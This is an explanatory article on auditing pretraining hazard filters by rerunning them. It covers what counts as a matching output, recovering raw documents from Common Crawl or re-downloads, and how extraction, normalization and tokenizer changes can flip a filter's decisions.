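# Rerunning a pretraining hazard filter to reproduce its original output

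## What a rerun involves and what a match would show

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. The developer trains the model on hundreds of billions of words or more, mostly from web pages, and the model learns to predict each fragment of text from the text before it. It also learns facts, a few of which could help someone build a weapon. Some developers therefore run a hazard filter before training, which is a set of steps for choosing which documents to remove because they could teach dangerous capabilities.

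In a rerun, an auditor, or someone acting for the auditor, runs the hazard filter again with the settings the developer recorded for the original run. The input is the raw snapshot, a stored copy of the source documents before any processing. The auditor then compares the new output with the original.

Developers filter pretraining data because later safeguards are easy to remove. A model that has learned to refuse a question still holds the answer, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights can train the refusal away. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They removed text on biological threats, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, and then attacked the models by training them further on the missing material. The filtered models withstood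 up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. The models could still use hazardous information that a user put into the prompt, so other defences have to cover that gap.

In Anthropic's study of the same approach, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document for content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed documents scoring above a cut-off and trained pairs of models from scratch, one with those documents and one without. At a cut-off of 0.939, filtering lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin above guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on tests of harmless abilities did not drop significantly.

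In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot applied the idea to hacking. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the removal. This intervention came later in training than the other two. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, and Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) places the removal in the mid-training data and the reinforcement-learning tasks.

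Outsiders mostly have to take such filters on trust. In its August 2025 *Deep Ignorance* blog post, EleutherAI complained that the model providers who reported safety filtering did not describe their methods, how much they removed or what difference it made. A fuller description would help, but it could still contain honest mistakes. A developer can believe that the filter ran at one setting when a stale configuration file supplied another, or that it covered the whole corpus when a crashed job skipped a few thousand files. Running the filter again on the same input might expose either mistake, while reading the documentation would not.

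### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built is a good example because they published its design and most of its figures. Its main input was 409,935,485 English-language web documents, about 500 billion tokens. They came from DCLM, a public corpus that its makers had filtered for quality, in a version from which the company Zyphra had removed duplicates. An auditor starting from the raw web pages would have to repeat that earlier processing. The final phase of training, called annealing, used a smaller set of about 89 million documents, with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions.

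The filter first uses plain string lookups to search every document for terms on a blocklist. A language model extracted the 6,178 terms from papers on hazardous biology. They range from "filoviruses" to "bioinformatics". Documents with too few hits, 91.58% of the web documents, go straight into the training corpus. The other 8.42%, about 34.5 million, go to a classifier and are called escalated documents.

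The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text. It gives each piece of text a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the content is hazardous. ModernBERT can read at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the program cuts longer documents into chunks and scores each one. It flags the whole document if any chunk exceeds the threshold of 0.0105. For a document with chunk scores s₁ to sₙ, the rule is:

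remove if max(s₁, …, sₙ) > 0.0105

The filter therefore removes the whole of a long report with nineteen chunks at 0.001 and one at 0.02. The threshold is very low, at an estimated probability of about 1%. O'Brien and colleagues chose it because it removed roughly 5% of the annealing data, and they preferred removing too much to removing too little. Scores can shift slightly between machines even when the text is the same, so a single chunk close to the threshold can change whether a rerun removes a document.

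The conference version of *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) illustrates the filtering process with three sentences. The filter keeps a sentence about Albert Camus because it contains no blocked term. "Cover your cough to prevent spreading pathogens" contains one, so it goes to the classifier, but the filter keeps it because it scores below the threshold. A sentence that begins to list the steps for creating a pathogen also contains a blocked term and goes to the classifier, and the filter removes it because it scores above the threshold.

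The paper's description is careful, but it doesn't fully specify the filter. In that illustration, a single blocked term is enough to escalate a document. In the text, the filter escalates documents with "two or more" terms, but according to the next sentence it keeps those that "do not contain more than two". A document with exactly two terms could therefore be escalated or kept. Both the 2025 and 2026 versions contain this conflict. There is also a smaller error in the table of annealing data, where the listed components add up to 88,961,637 documents but the printed total is 89,061,637. Neither problem matters much to the paper's findings, but an auditor who rebuilt the filter from the text alone would have to guess the escalation rule, and a wrong guess could change how the filter handles a great many documents.

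O'Brien and colleagues trained models on several variants of the filter. The "weak filter" in the paper's main text uses the classifier only on the annealing data, while a separate end-to-end weak variant uses it throughout. The scores below come from the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* and average two tests of biology knowledge related to weapons. Guessing gives about 25% on these tests, and a lower score indicates less of this knowledge.

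| Variant | Web documents (pretraining) | Annealing documents | Hazard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | nothing removed | nothing removed | 39.66% |
| Strong | blocklist alone, 8.42% removed | blocklist alone, 9.36% removed | 29.90% |
| Weak (main text) | blocklist alone, 8.42% removed | blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105, 4.96% removed | 30.38% |
| Weak, end to end | blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | 30.50% |
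| Extra weak | blocklist, then classifier at 0.5, 0.94% removed | blocklist, then classifier at 0.5, 2.02% removed | 33.70% |

These differences determine how hard a rerun would be. The strong filter removes whatever the blocklist catches, without using the classifier, and string lookups should give the same answer on any computer with the same text, list and matching code. The main-text weak filter treats the 410 million web documents the same way and uses the classifier only at the annealing stage. At that stage, it also replaces the documents it removes with others that the blocklist escalated and the classifier approved, to keep the share of scientific text steady. A rerun therefore has to reproduce both the removals and the replacements.

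Rerunning the filter is affordable compared with training a model. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that running the two-stage filter over both datasets took about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, a quarter of one percent of what training one model took. The ratio is higher in machine time, at about 18 percent. Their full filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, while training took about 15,600. Processor-hours are the better basis for an auditor's budget.

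### Four grades of sameness

Whether a rerun has produced "the same corpus" depends on what counts as the same. For example, a raw snapshot might contain four web pages: a recipe, a hospital leaflet on influenza, a virology protocol and a football report. The original run removes the protocol and keeps the other three.

The strictest grade requires identical bytes. The auditor computes a hash of each output file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes, and compares it with the hash of the original. Suppose the rerun keeps the right three pages but writes the football report ahead of the leaflet because two processors finished in a different order. The hashes differ and the rerun fails, although the model would have had the same pages to learn from. A pass at this grade is very strong evidence and very easy to check.

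A looser grade of match requires the same set of documents but ignores their order and packaging. The reshuffled output meets this standard. It would fail if newer software had changed the recipe's curly quotation marks to straight ones, because the recipe would then differ from the original version.

Agreement on decisions comes next. The auditor compares what each run kept or removed, counting only shared inputs, the documents that reached both runs with the same text. Suppose the football site has since demanded deletion of its report, leaving three pages in the auditor's snapshot. The rerun keeps the recipe and the leaflet and removes the protocol. Its output has one page fewer than the original, but all three decisions agree. If the rerun had also removed the leaflet, that would have been a decision flip, meaning a shared document kept in one run and removed in the other, and the mismatch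 rate would have been one in three.

This grade suits an audit of the filter best because it separates the filter's behaviour from losses that happened earlier. It can also make the rerun look more conclusive than it is. If half the snapshot has disappeared, perfect agreement on the other half leaves the missing documents unexamined, so the auditor has to report how many documents the comparison left out.

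The loosest grade of match requires only that the corpus have the same effect on a trained model. In Deep Ignorance, the strong filter and the end-to-end weak filter removed 9.36% and 4.96% of the annealing documents, a difference of about 3.9 million documents in that dataset alone, yet the resulting models scored 29.90% and 30.50% on the hazard test. A gap that small may well be noise. A variant that combined weak filtering of the web documents with strong filtering of the annealing data removed more than the end-to-end weak filter but scored slightly worse, at 30.97%. Even the extra-weak filter, which removed about a ninth as many web documents as the strong one, achieved some 60% of the strong filter's reduction in the score. Similar test results are therefore poor evidence that two runs applied the same filter, but they are useful for judging whether a known difference between two corpora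 matters. They are also by far the most expensive to obtain, because someone has to train a model on the rerun's output.

### What a match supports

If the rerun succeeds at one of the stricter grades, the auditor may conclude that the recorded procedure, applied to this snapshot, yields this output. This is useful because a rerun can expose differences between the recorded procedure and the one actually used. If a developer had recorded a threshold of 0.0105 but used 0.5, the figures in Deep Ignorance suggest that the filter would have removed about 1.8 million documents from the annealing data instead of 4.4 million, a difference an auditor would easily notice. A rerun would also reveal a skipped batch of files or an outdated blocklist if the error affected more documents than the ordinary noise between runs.

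A match is no evidence that the filter catches hazards, because a faithful rerun repeats the original's mistakes. On one set of labelled test documents, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged 98.21% of the hazardous ones, but only 44.02% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A rerun would miss the same 2% of hazardous documents and flag the same harmless ones.

Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on synthetic test documents, and a large model prompted with a written definition of harmful content did best. When they added it as a second step in the actual filter, the trained model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. An auditor could reproduce that corpus byte for byte and verify the filter's output even though the filter didn't work.

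A match also doesn't show that the model was trained on the filtered corpus. The developer could have filtered the data, stored the result and trained on the unfiltered version, by accident or on purpose. It could also have produced the "original" output a week before the audit. Ruling this out takes separate evidence about the training run, such as logs that record the hashes of the files the training program read. Data from later stages can also bring back what the filter removed. According to Maier, Moonshot traced its model's hacking ability to security material in general mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. A rerun limited to the first round of pretraining would cover neither. A rerun also cannot reveal documents that someone left out of the snapshot, so the snapshot needs its own check.

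A failed match may indicate a false record, but lost pages, newer software and small numerical differences in the classifier can also cause one when nobody is at fault.

No developer, evaluator or regulator appears to have carried out or required such a rerun. The published accounts of the EleutherAI, Anthropic and Moonshot filters mention none, but this is weak evidence because a confidential audit would not appear in them. Deep Ignorance comes closest to making a rerun possible for outsiders. As of March 2026, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* collection on the hosting site Hugging Face offered the trained models and both unfiltered datasets, but no filtered corpus. O'Brien and colleagues released filtering code separately. Someone who ran the filter on the public data could check the result against the published percentages, but would need the original output from EleutherAI to compare individual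 documents.

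## Recovering the raw documents

To rerun the filter, an auditor first needs the documents that went into it, as they stood at the time. The developer may have kept a raw snapshot. If the pages came from a public archive, the auditor can get them from there. If neither is available, a list of web addresses may survive, and the auditor can download each page again.

The snapshot is by far the best of these because it preserves the exact bytes, including pages that have since disappeared and material that was never public. But the developer supplies it, so the auditor has to trust that nothing is missing or altered. The developer also bears the cost and legal risk of storing it. A public archive is outside the developer's control, which makes quiet tampering much harder, but it covers only the parts of the open web that its crawler fetched. A list of addresses costs little to store but preserves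 none of the text.

### How Common Crawl stores a page

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes free copies of part of the public web about once a month. It is the original source of DCLM, the corpus that supplied the web documents in Deep Ignorance. Each crawl is a separate, dated release. The October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371.19 tebibytes of uncompressed content, according to Common Crawl. One month's crawl can't replace another's because the pages differ. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 0.7 billion addresses, about a third of that month's total, that Common Crawl had never visited before.

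The pages are stored in WARC files, a standard archive format. Each file is a series of records, and each record contains what a web server sent back and when. The August crawl has 100,000 of these files, with roughly 21,000 pages in each. To fetch one page without downloading the whole file, a user looks up the file's name, the record's starting byte and the record's length in an index. Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* gives a worked example with a page from the organisation's own site, captured on 16 October 2025. The record starts at byte 160,581,106 and is 12,695 bytes long, so the user requests bytes 160,581,106 to 160,593,800 and decompresses them.

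*MoganBert-TR* (Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay, 2026) used the same kind of request at scale to collect recent Turkish pages for a language model. Its pipeline processed 430 to 590 records a second. At that speed, one pass over as many records as Deep Ignorance has web documents would take eight to eleven days.

The address and the month aren't enough to identify a page. Common Crawl's example lookup returns two captures from the same crawl, taken two days apart, one with "www" in the address and one without, and their checksums differ. The readable text may well be the same in both, but an auditor couldn't know which one the original run used. The developer therefore has to record the file name, starting byte and length for every document.

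Common Crawl also truncates very large pages. The limit was 1 mebibyte before the March 2025 crawl and has been 5 mebibytes since (Common Crawl, 2025). A rerun from the archive uses the same truncated text, while a fresh download restores the rest of the page. With a filter like the one in Deep Ignorance, extra text can only add blocklist hits and chunks to score, so the restored text can cause the filter to remove a document it originally kept, but will hardly ever cause it to keep one it originally removed.

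### What happens after a removal request

Publishers have been asking Common Crawl for years to delete their articles. In November 2025, its executive director wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) that Common Crawl can't edit WARC files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools and indexes. By this account, the stored copy of a "removed" page stays in place.

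Press reports also suggest that the old text is still in the archives. The New York Times asked for removal in July 2023, and that November its spokesperson was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. The Atlantic's reporter later found many Times articles still there, according to PPC Land. In April 2026 the News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade body, complained in *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026) that some members had sent requests more than two and a half years earlier without result. A second trade body, Digital Content Next, followed with a cease-and-desist letter. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports the group's allegation that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying and later blamed technical costs for failing to do so. The publishers are not neutral, but Skrenta largely agrees with them that the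 old text is still in the files.

Since September 2025, Common Crawl has published an opt-out registry listing every legal request it has received. Tobitt notes that one entry covers more than 900 news sites. The registry doesn't show which stored pages Common Crawl deleted or when, so an auditor can't use it to tell whether a given WARC file has changed.

So a failed index search is poor evidence that a page is gone. An auditor who looks up a Times article by its address may get "no captures", while one who has the file name and byte positions from the original run could probably still fetch it. That may change, because Common Crawl's terms of use allow it to remove any content at any time, as the News Media Alliance pointed out. If it rewrote a file to drop one article, every later record in the file would move, and the stored positions would fail for thousands of other pages. With a saved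 copy of the index and its checksums, an auditor could at least detect the problem.

### Downloading the pages again

A list of addresses is a much weaker starting point because web pages disappear quickly. In 2024 the Pew Research Center published a test of 5.4 million addresses from 2013 to 2023, drawn from Common Crawl and Wikipedia. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) revisits that sample. About 26% of the addresses were dead, including 16% that had a copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine and about 10% that did not. Losses were much higher among older pages, with 38% of the general web pages from 2013 gone a decade later. Another study found that about 65% of 27.3 million addresses from 1996 to 2021 were dead by 2023, and that most of the dead ones had failed within their first few years.

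A Wayback Machine copy is only a partial solution, since it may date from a different month than the developer's copy. The Wayback Machine also isn't fully independent of Common Crawl. It has added Common Crawl's recent data, which is why it appeared to have preserved nearly all the dead pages from the last three years of Pew's sample.

These figures don't account for pages that still load but have changed. The Internet Archive relied on server status codes, so an address that now leads to a parked domain, or to an error page that returns a success code, counted as alive. News sites also correct articles and companies rewrite product pages, and an auditor's download would succeed without any sign that the text was different. The share of usable pages is therefore lower than the share of live ones, by an amount these studies don't measure.

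Many sites have also blocked crawlers. Common Crawl doesn't crawl sites that block its crawler, as its engineer Greg Lindahl confirmed in *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl* (2025). By May 2026, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Internet Archive's access, according to a Nieman Lab analysis quoted in Techdirt's *internet archive* coverage. The number of hosts in Common Crawl's crawls also fell by about 16%, from 47.6 million in July 2025 (Vaughan, 2025, *July 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*) to 40.2 million in August 2026. Blocking may explain part of that fall, but so could a change in how Common Crawl chooses pages. A new block doesn't affect crawls that Common Crawl has already published, but it does hinder an auditor who has to download everything again.

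The best-known attempt to rebuild a training corpus from links is OpenWebText, which recreates the WebText corpus OpenAI used to train GPT-2. WebText was about 40 gigabytes of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. OpenAI excluded Wikipedia and cleaned the rest with undisclosed rules. It released neither the corpus nor the code, as OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* recounts. Gokaslan and Cohen (2019), in *OpenWebText Corpus*, took the links from a public dump of Reddit posts, downloaded the pages and extracted the text, then removed non-English pages, near-duplicates and documents shorter than 128 tokens. This left 8,013,769 documents, also about 40 gigabytes.

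The matching size is not evidence that the contents match. Gokaslan and Cohen had to substitute their own cleaning rules for OpenAI's, and looser rules could have made up for the text lost to dead links. Without the original, outsiders couldn't compare the two corpora document by document. OpenWebText succeeded as a substitute, and researchers have trained models on it ever since, but it couldn't have been used to audit OpenAI's corpus. OpenWebText has also become hard to reproduce because, according to OpenWebText2, its original code is no longer available.

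### Sources no outsider can fetch

Some inputs were never on the open web, or not in a form that an auditor could collect. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a model whose web data began as 245 billion raw pages, more than a hundred times the size of Common Crawl's October release. The pages came from "a mixture of third-party providers" and a selected part of Common Crawl. Reflection doesn't name the providers or give their share in its description of this step. The company extracted the text with its own private software and removed exact duplicates, which left 97 billion documents. It also filtered harmful content from the pretraining data. An auditor might want to rerun that filter, but an outsider couldn't assemble the input without Reflection's help.

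The main web corpus in the K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) started from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and came to about 6.4 billion documents after processing. The team released its complete training data, and an outsider can get the same 99 snapshots for as long as Common Crawl keeps them.

A publisher may license its archive to one developer for training but forbid sharing the text with anyone else, including an auditor. Some research datasets are open only to approved users, and their owners can change or withdraw them. Yılmaz and colleagues used an AI model to read text from books, theses and legal publications, so anyone repeating their work would need the same scans. Purchased crawls may also become unavailable. The New York Times and several regional newspapers have accused the browser company Brave of selling scraped news to AI developers, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer'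 For Scraped Content*. If a supplier had to delete its collection after such a dispute, the developer's copy might be the only one left.

In all these cases, the practical option is to run the audit on the developer's machines under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor then depends on the developer for the input. A provider could reduce that dependence by giving the auditor its own list of what it delivered.

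### How far missing documents can mislead

Suppose an auditor recovers 97% of the documents and the rerun agrees with the original on almost all of them. Documents often go missing for reasons connected to their content, so the other 3% may not be a random sample, and the rate of agreement on them could be different.

The opt-out list that the News Media Alliance sent to Common Crawl includes statnews.com, which covers medicine and biotechnology, along with health.com and verywellhealth.com. With a biological blocklist, an article about an Ebola outbreak is far more likely than the average web page to be escalated, and escalated documents are the most prone to decision flips. Losing such sites removes hard cases from the comparison and makes the rerun look better than it is. The list also includes allrecipes.com, several hunting magazines and hundreds of small-town newspapers, so for some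 corpora the missing sites could instead make the rerun look worse than it is. The auditor has to check what kind of documents are missing.

It's possible to put limits on the damage without knowing anything about the missing documents. Let m be the share of inputs that are missing and r the mismatch rate among the documents the auditor could compare. The overall mismatch rate R, over all the original inputs, must then satisfy:

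(1 − m) × r ≤ R ≤ (1 − m) × r + m

The lower limit applies if no missing document would have flipped, and the upper limit applies if all of them would have. For example, if 30,000 documents are missing from a corpus of 1,000,000 and the auditor finds 970 flips among the other 970,000, the mismatch rate is 0.1% of compared documents.

| Assumption about the 30,000 missing documents | Flips among them | Overall mismatch rate |
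|---|---|---|
| None would flip (best case) | 0 | 0.097% |
| They flip as often as the rest | 30 | 0.100% |
| Only escalated documents can flip, and 8.42% were escalated | at most 2,526 | at most 0.350% |
| Only escalated documents can flip, and 40% were escalated | at most 12,000 | at most 1.297% |
| All would flip (worst case) | 30,000 | 3.097% |

The upper limit on the mismatch rate is about thirty times the rate the auditor measured, nearly all of it because of the missing documents. Even if the other 97% matched perfectly, the limit would still be 3%. If a fresh download lost 26% of its pages, as in Pew's sample, the limit would be at least 26%, which is too high to be useful.

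The two middle rows, marked "at most", show how a log from the original run can narrow the range. If the blocklist escalates the same documents every time, the documents it didn't escalate can't flip. The 8.42% is the escalation rate for web documents in Deep Ignorance, and the 40% is an invented figure for a set heavy in health news. But this relies on the accuracy of the developer's log, which is one of the things the auditor is checking.

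The missing documents are a bigger problem if the auditor cares mainly about removals. Suppose the filter removed 5% of this corpus, or 50,000 documents. If the missing documents were a random sample, about 1,500 of them would be removals. In the worst case, all 30,000 missing documents were removals, and the auditor has checked only 20,000 of the 50,000.

If the developer still has the filtered corpus, the auditor can do part of the check without the raw documents. The corpus contains the extracted text of every document that the original run kept, so the auditor can run the filter on that text and see whether it now removes anything. This tests for hazardous documents that the original run wrongly kept, which is the more serious kind of error. It can't test the removals, or the step that turned raw pages into text. A missing page can also affect what happens to other documents. For example,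 the rerun may keep a near-copy that the pipeline would have discarded if the page had been present.

### Hashes and the duty to delete

A developer that can't keep the text may still keep a list of hashes, one for each raw file. If the auditor later finds a candidate copy in Common Crawl or gets one from the publisher, a matching hash shows that it's the same file. The list also records how many files the filter received. If the developer gave the list to an outside party at the time of the original run, it can't secretly replace documents later.

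A hash can't be used to recover the text, or to tell whether the document was hazardous or the filter classified it correctly. It also doesn't prove that a real document existed, because a developer could hash random bytes. Nor can it be used to recognise a nearly identical copy. If only the date in a page's footer has changed, a new download won't match the stored hash, so stored hashes help far more with archives than with fresh downloads.

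How useful a hash is to an auditor depends on what the developer hashed and which method it used. Common Crawl computes its checksums from the captured content, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes hashes of the extracted text. An auditor could match those only by extracting the text in the same way. Common Crawl uses SHA-1 and Reflection used MD5. Both are adequate for detecting accidental changes, but specialists can construct two different files with the same hash under either, so a developer that wants to convince a suspicious auditor should use a newer method such as SHA-256.

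Publishers demand the deletion of raw text on copyright grounds. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, and limits how long an organisation may keep such data in identifiable form. Raw web pages contain many names, addresses and medical stories that later cleaning might remove. A raw snapshot also contains the hazardous documents that the filter was built to remove, and a thief who also had a list of the filter's decisions could easily find them. An audit is a good reason to keep the data for a while under tight access controls, but it doesn't automatically override any of these duties.

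Gokaslan and Cohen responded to copyright complaints by promising to remove the material from the next release of OpenWebText. Older releases stay intact for anyone who already has them, which helps an auditor but may not satisfy the person complaining. With a private snapshot, the developer can do better by arranging the rerun soon after the original run, while the text is still there, and deleting documents afterwards as requests come in. If a request can't wait until the rerun, the developer can log the deletion with the date, the document's hash, whether the blocklist escalated the document and what the filter decided. The auditor then at least knows how many documents are missing and how many of them the filter had removed.

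## Text extraction, tokenizers and other software that changes between versions

Once an auditor has the original bytes of a web page, several programs extract the text, check its language, normalize its characters, search it for blocklist terms and split it into tokens for the classifier. A new version of any of these programs can give a different result for the same page, and so can an unrecorded setting.

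A hypothetical web page has a navigation menu at the top, then an article about an Ebola outbreak with a table of laboratory findings in the middle, then readers' comments.

### Getting the text out of the page

HTML mixes the article with menus, adverts and code, so an extraction tool has to separate the article's text from the rest. Trafilatura, a popular Python library for this, has options for including tables and comments. If the developer recorded only the library's name, the auditor gets the defaults of whichever version they install. If two of the article's blocklist terms appear only in its table, a run that drops tables will miss them, and the page may enter the corpus without reaching the classifier.

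The format of the crawled page also matters. Besides the raw WARC records, Common Crawl offers WET files, which contain extracted plain text. Yılmaz and colleagues ran trafilatura on the WARC records instead of using the WET text because the WET text contained boilerplate and leftover menus. C4, which Google built from the April 2019 crawl, starts from WET files, according to the build code in the history of Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4*. Leftover menus could easily affect a hazard filter. "Bioinformatics" is on the Deep Ignorance blocklist, so if a university has that word in its site menu and the menu stays in the text, every page on the site gets at least one hit.

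An auditor of Deep Ignorance can skip text extraction because the DCLM release that the project used is already plain text. A developer who starts from raw pages could let auditors skip it too by storing the extracted text with the pages.

### Checking the language

Many pipelines next discard pages in unwanted languages. One common tool for this, langdetect, can vary between runs unless the user fixes its seed, the number that sets the starting point of a program's random choices. According to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, text that is too short or too ambiguous may get a different result on every run. In an example on that page, langdetect rates the phrase "Otec matka syn" as 57% likely to be Slovak, 29% Polish and 13% Czech.

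C4's build code sets the seed to 0 and keeps a page only if langdetect gives English a probability of at least 99%. Without the seed, a page near that threshold could pass in one run and fail in another. The Ebola article is long and plainly English, so it would probably pass every time. A short page made up mostly of gene names and Latin species names is more likely to be dropped, and it is also the kind of page a biological filter should examine.

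Setting langdetect's seed doesn't protect against changes to langdetect itself or to earlier steps in the pipeline. C4's code checks the language after cleaning the page, because removing lines can change which language predominates. If a new version of the cleaning step drops different lines, langdetect gets different text and can return a different answer even with the same seed. Yılmaz and colleagues used fastText instead, with a named model file, so an auditor can at least hash that one file and compare it.

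### Matching a Greek letter

A blocklist lookup compares characters by their numerical codes, and characters that look alike can have different codes. Unicode, the standard that assigns the codes, has an ordinary Greek β and several mathematical ones. Scanning software can also confuse β with the similar-looking German letter ß. Programs often normalize text to reduce these variations. The most aggressive standard method, NFKC, converts the mathematical β to the ordinary one but leaves ß unchanged.

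O'Brien and colleagues print 100 randomly chosen blocklist terms, and five of them contain Greek letters, including "ifn-α/β" (two types of interferon, an immune protein). If the sample is typical, about 300 of the 6,178 terms on the full list do. All the printed terms are in lower case, so the matching code has to ignore case or it will miss "IFN-α/β" in an ordinary article.

Hyphens can also cause mismatches. Publishers often use a non-breaking hyphen to keep a term from splitting across two lines. NFKC converts it to a different typographic hyphen, so a blocklist term typed with a keyboard hyphen still won't match. Some pipelines instead delete every non-ASCII character, which turns the term into "ifn-/" and matches nothing unless the blocklist went through the same step. Unicode keeps the normalized form of existing characters stable across versions, so the main risk here is that nobody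 recorded which method the original filter used.

Suppose the Ebola article contains three blocklist terms, "filoviruses", "viral evolution" and "IFN-α/β", and a shorter article contains only the first and last. The table shows the result under each of the two escalation rules in *Deep Ignorance*.

| Page | Hyphen in "IFN-α/β" | Terms found | Escalated at "two or more"? | Escalated at "more than two"? |
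|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola article | keyboard | 3 | yes | yes |
| Ebola article | non-breaking | 2 | yes | no |
| Shorter article | keyboard | 2 | yes | no |
| Shorter article | non-breaking | 1 | no | no |

Under either rule, the hyphen alone can determine whether one of the pages goes to the classifier. The strong filter has no classifier, so there the hyphen determines whether the page stays in the corpus.

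The matching method can matter as much as the characters. The printed sample includes "hla class i", and a simple search for that string also finds it inside "HLA class II", a different group of proteins. A search for whole words doesn't. Another term, "cd10+ b cells", fails if the auditor uses regular expressions, a pattern language in which a plus sign means "one or more of the previous character". The pattern matches "cd10 b cells" and misses the term as written. O'Brien and colleagues describe their method as simple string lookups, which rules out the plus-sign problem but doesn't settle whether they matched whole words.

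### Why a written description isn't enough

The two escalation rules can't both be right. The evidence favours "two or more", which O'Brien and colleagues repeat in the paper's appendix and in their blog post. But the filter ran from code, where the rules differ by one character (">=" or ">"). The released code would be better evidence than the written descriptions, provided that it's the version that produced the training data.

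An auditor with the original blocklist could also test both rules on the public web documents to see which one escalates 8.42% of them. If neither does, the auditor could try other interpretations. For example, the wording doesn't specify whether three mentions of "filoviruses" count as one term or three.

C4 is a clearer case because its description and code are both public. According to the dataset card, C4's bad-word filter removes every document that contains a word on its list. But the code checks only lines that survived earlier cleaning, so it misses listed words in headings without closing punctuation. It also requires a character before the word, so it misses listed words at the start of a line. An auditor who followed the description would remove pages that the original code kept.

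Even comments in the code can be wrong. One describes the validation split as 0.01% of pages, but the line next to it selects 0.1% (one page in 1,000), which matches the published counts. Another describes a function as returning the first copy of a page with a given address, but the function returns the last. For an audit, the developer should therefore preserve the exact code that ran and the value it received for every setting.

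### How a boundary can change a score

Before the classifier can score a page, a tokenizer has to split the text into tokens and give each one a number. The classifier was trained with one tokenizer's numbering, so using another model's tokenizer would ruin its scores, and the auditor would soon notice. Smaller changes are easier to miss. A new release might treat repeated spaces differently, or a program might start counting the special markers at each end of a chunk towards the length limit. If the limit is 8,192 tokens, the two markers would leave room for 8,190 tokens of text, and the tenth boundary in a long document would fall 20 tokens earlier.

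The amount of text that fits within a token limit depends on the tokenizer. When Yılmaz and colleagues compared Turkish tokenizers on a set of Wikipedia articles, one of their own averaged 4.705 characters per token and that of another model, TabiBERT, averaged 4.010. At those rates, a chunk of 8,192 tokens would hold about 38,500 characters with the first and 32,900 with the second. They also found that standard normalization removes the indentation from computer code, so different programs can become the same sequence of tokens. In their test on code files, their own tokenizer could reproduce every file from its tokens, while TabiBERT's could reproduce 49% and that of BERTurk, an older model, could reproduce none.

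Moving a chunk boundary can change a document's score because the Deep Ignorance filter uses the highest chunk score. Suppose a 10,000-token report has a hazardous passage from token 8,000 to 8,400, and the first boundary splits it in two. If a new tokenizer version produces 3% fewer tokens, the whole passage falls in the first chunk. The scores below are invented, but the threshold is real.

| Run | Position of the passage | Chunk scores | Highest score | Decision at 0.0105 |
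|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | tokens 8,000–8,400, split between chunks | 0.006 and 0.009 | 0.009 | keep |
| Rerun | tokens 7,760–8,148, all in the first chunk | 0.019 and 0.001 | 0.019 | remove |

The text is the same, so this is a decision flip. The opposite flip could happen just as easily if a boundary that used to fall after the passage now cut through it.

Only documents longer than one chunk can flip for this reason. The 410 million web documents in Deep Ignorance average about 1,220 tokens, so no more than 15% of them can exceed 8,192 tokens, and the true share is probably much smaller. Escalated documents may well be longer than average, though, since a longer text has more chances to contain blocklist terms. O'Brien and colleagues describe the classifier without giving the chunk length or saying whether neighbouring chunks overlap, and an auditor would need to know both.

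### When the filter removes single tokens

In Deep Ignorance, a tokenizer change can affect which documents the filter keeps but not the text inside them. If a filter works on individual tokens, a tokenizer change can also affect what gets filtered within a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested such a filter on medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier scored every token in the training data. One version of the method kept the flagged tokens in the model's input but didn't train the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder.

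The results give developers a reason to adopt the method. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting training computation by a factor of more than 7,000. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting it by a factor of about 30.

The output of a token-level filter would be much harder to reproduce. In Rathi and Radford's corpus, the token-level filter altered about 77% of documents, whereas their document-level classifier flagged 18%. Small differences also add up within a document. If a rerun changes one token decision in 1,000, and the changes fall independently, the chance that a 1,000-token document comes out identical is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A mismatch in 0.1% of tokens would then produce a mismatch in about 63% of documents of that length. In practice, changes would probably cluster in certain passages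 and affect fewer documents, but the auditor would still have to report whether they had counted tokens or documents.

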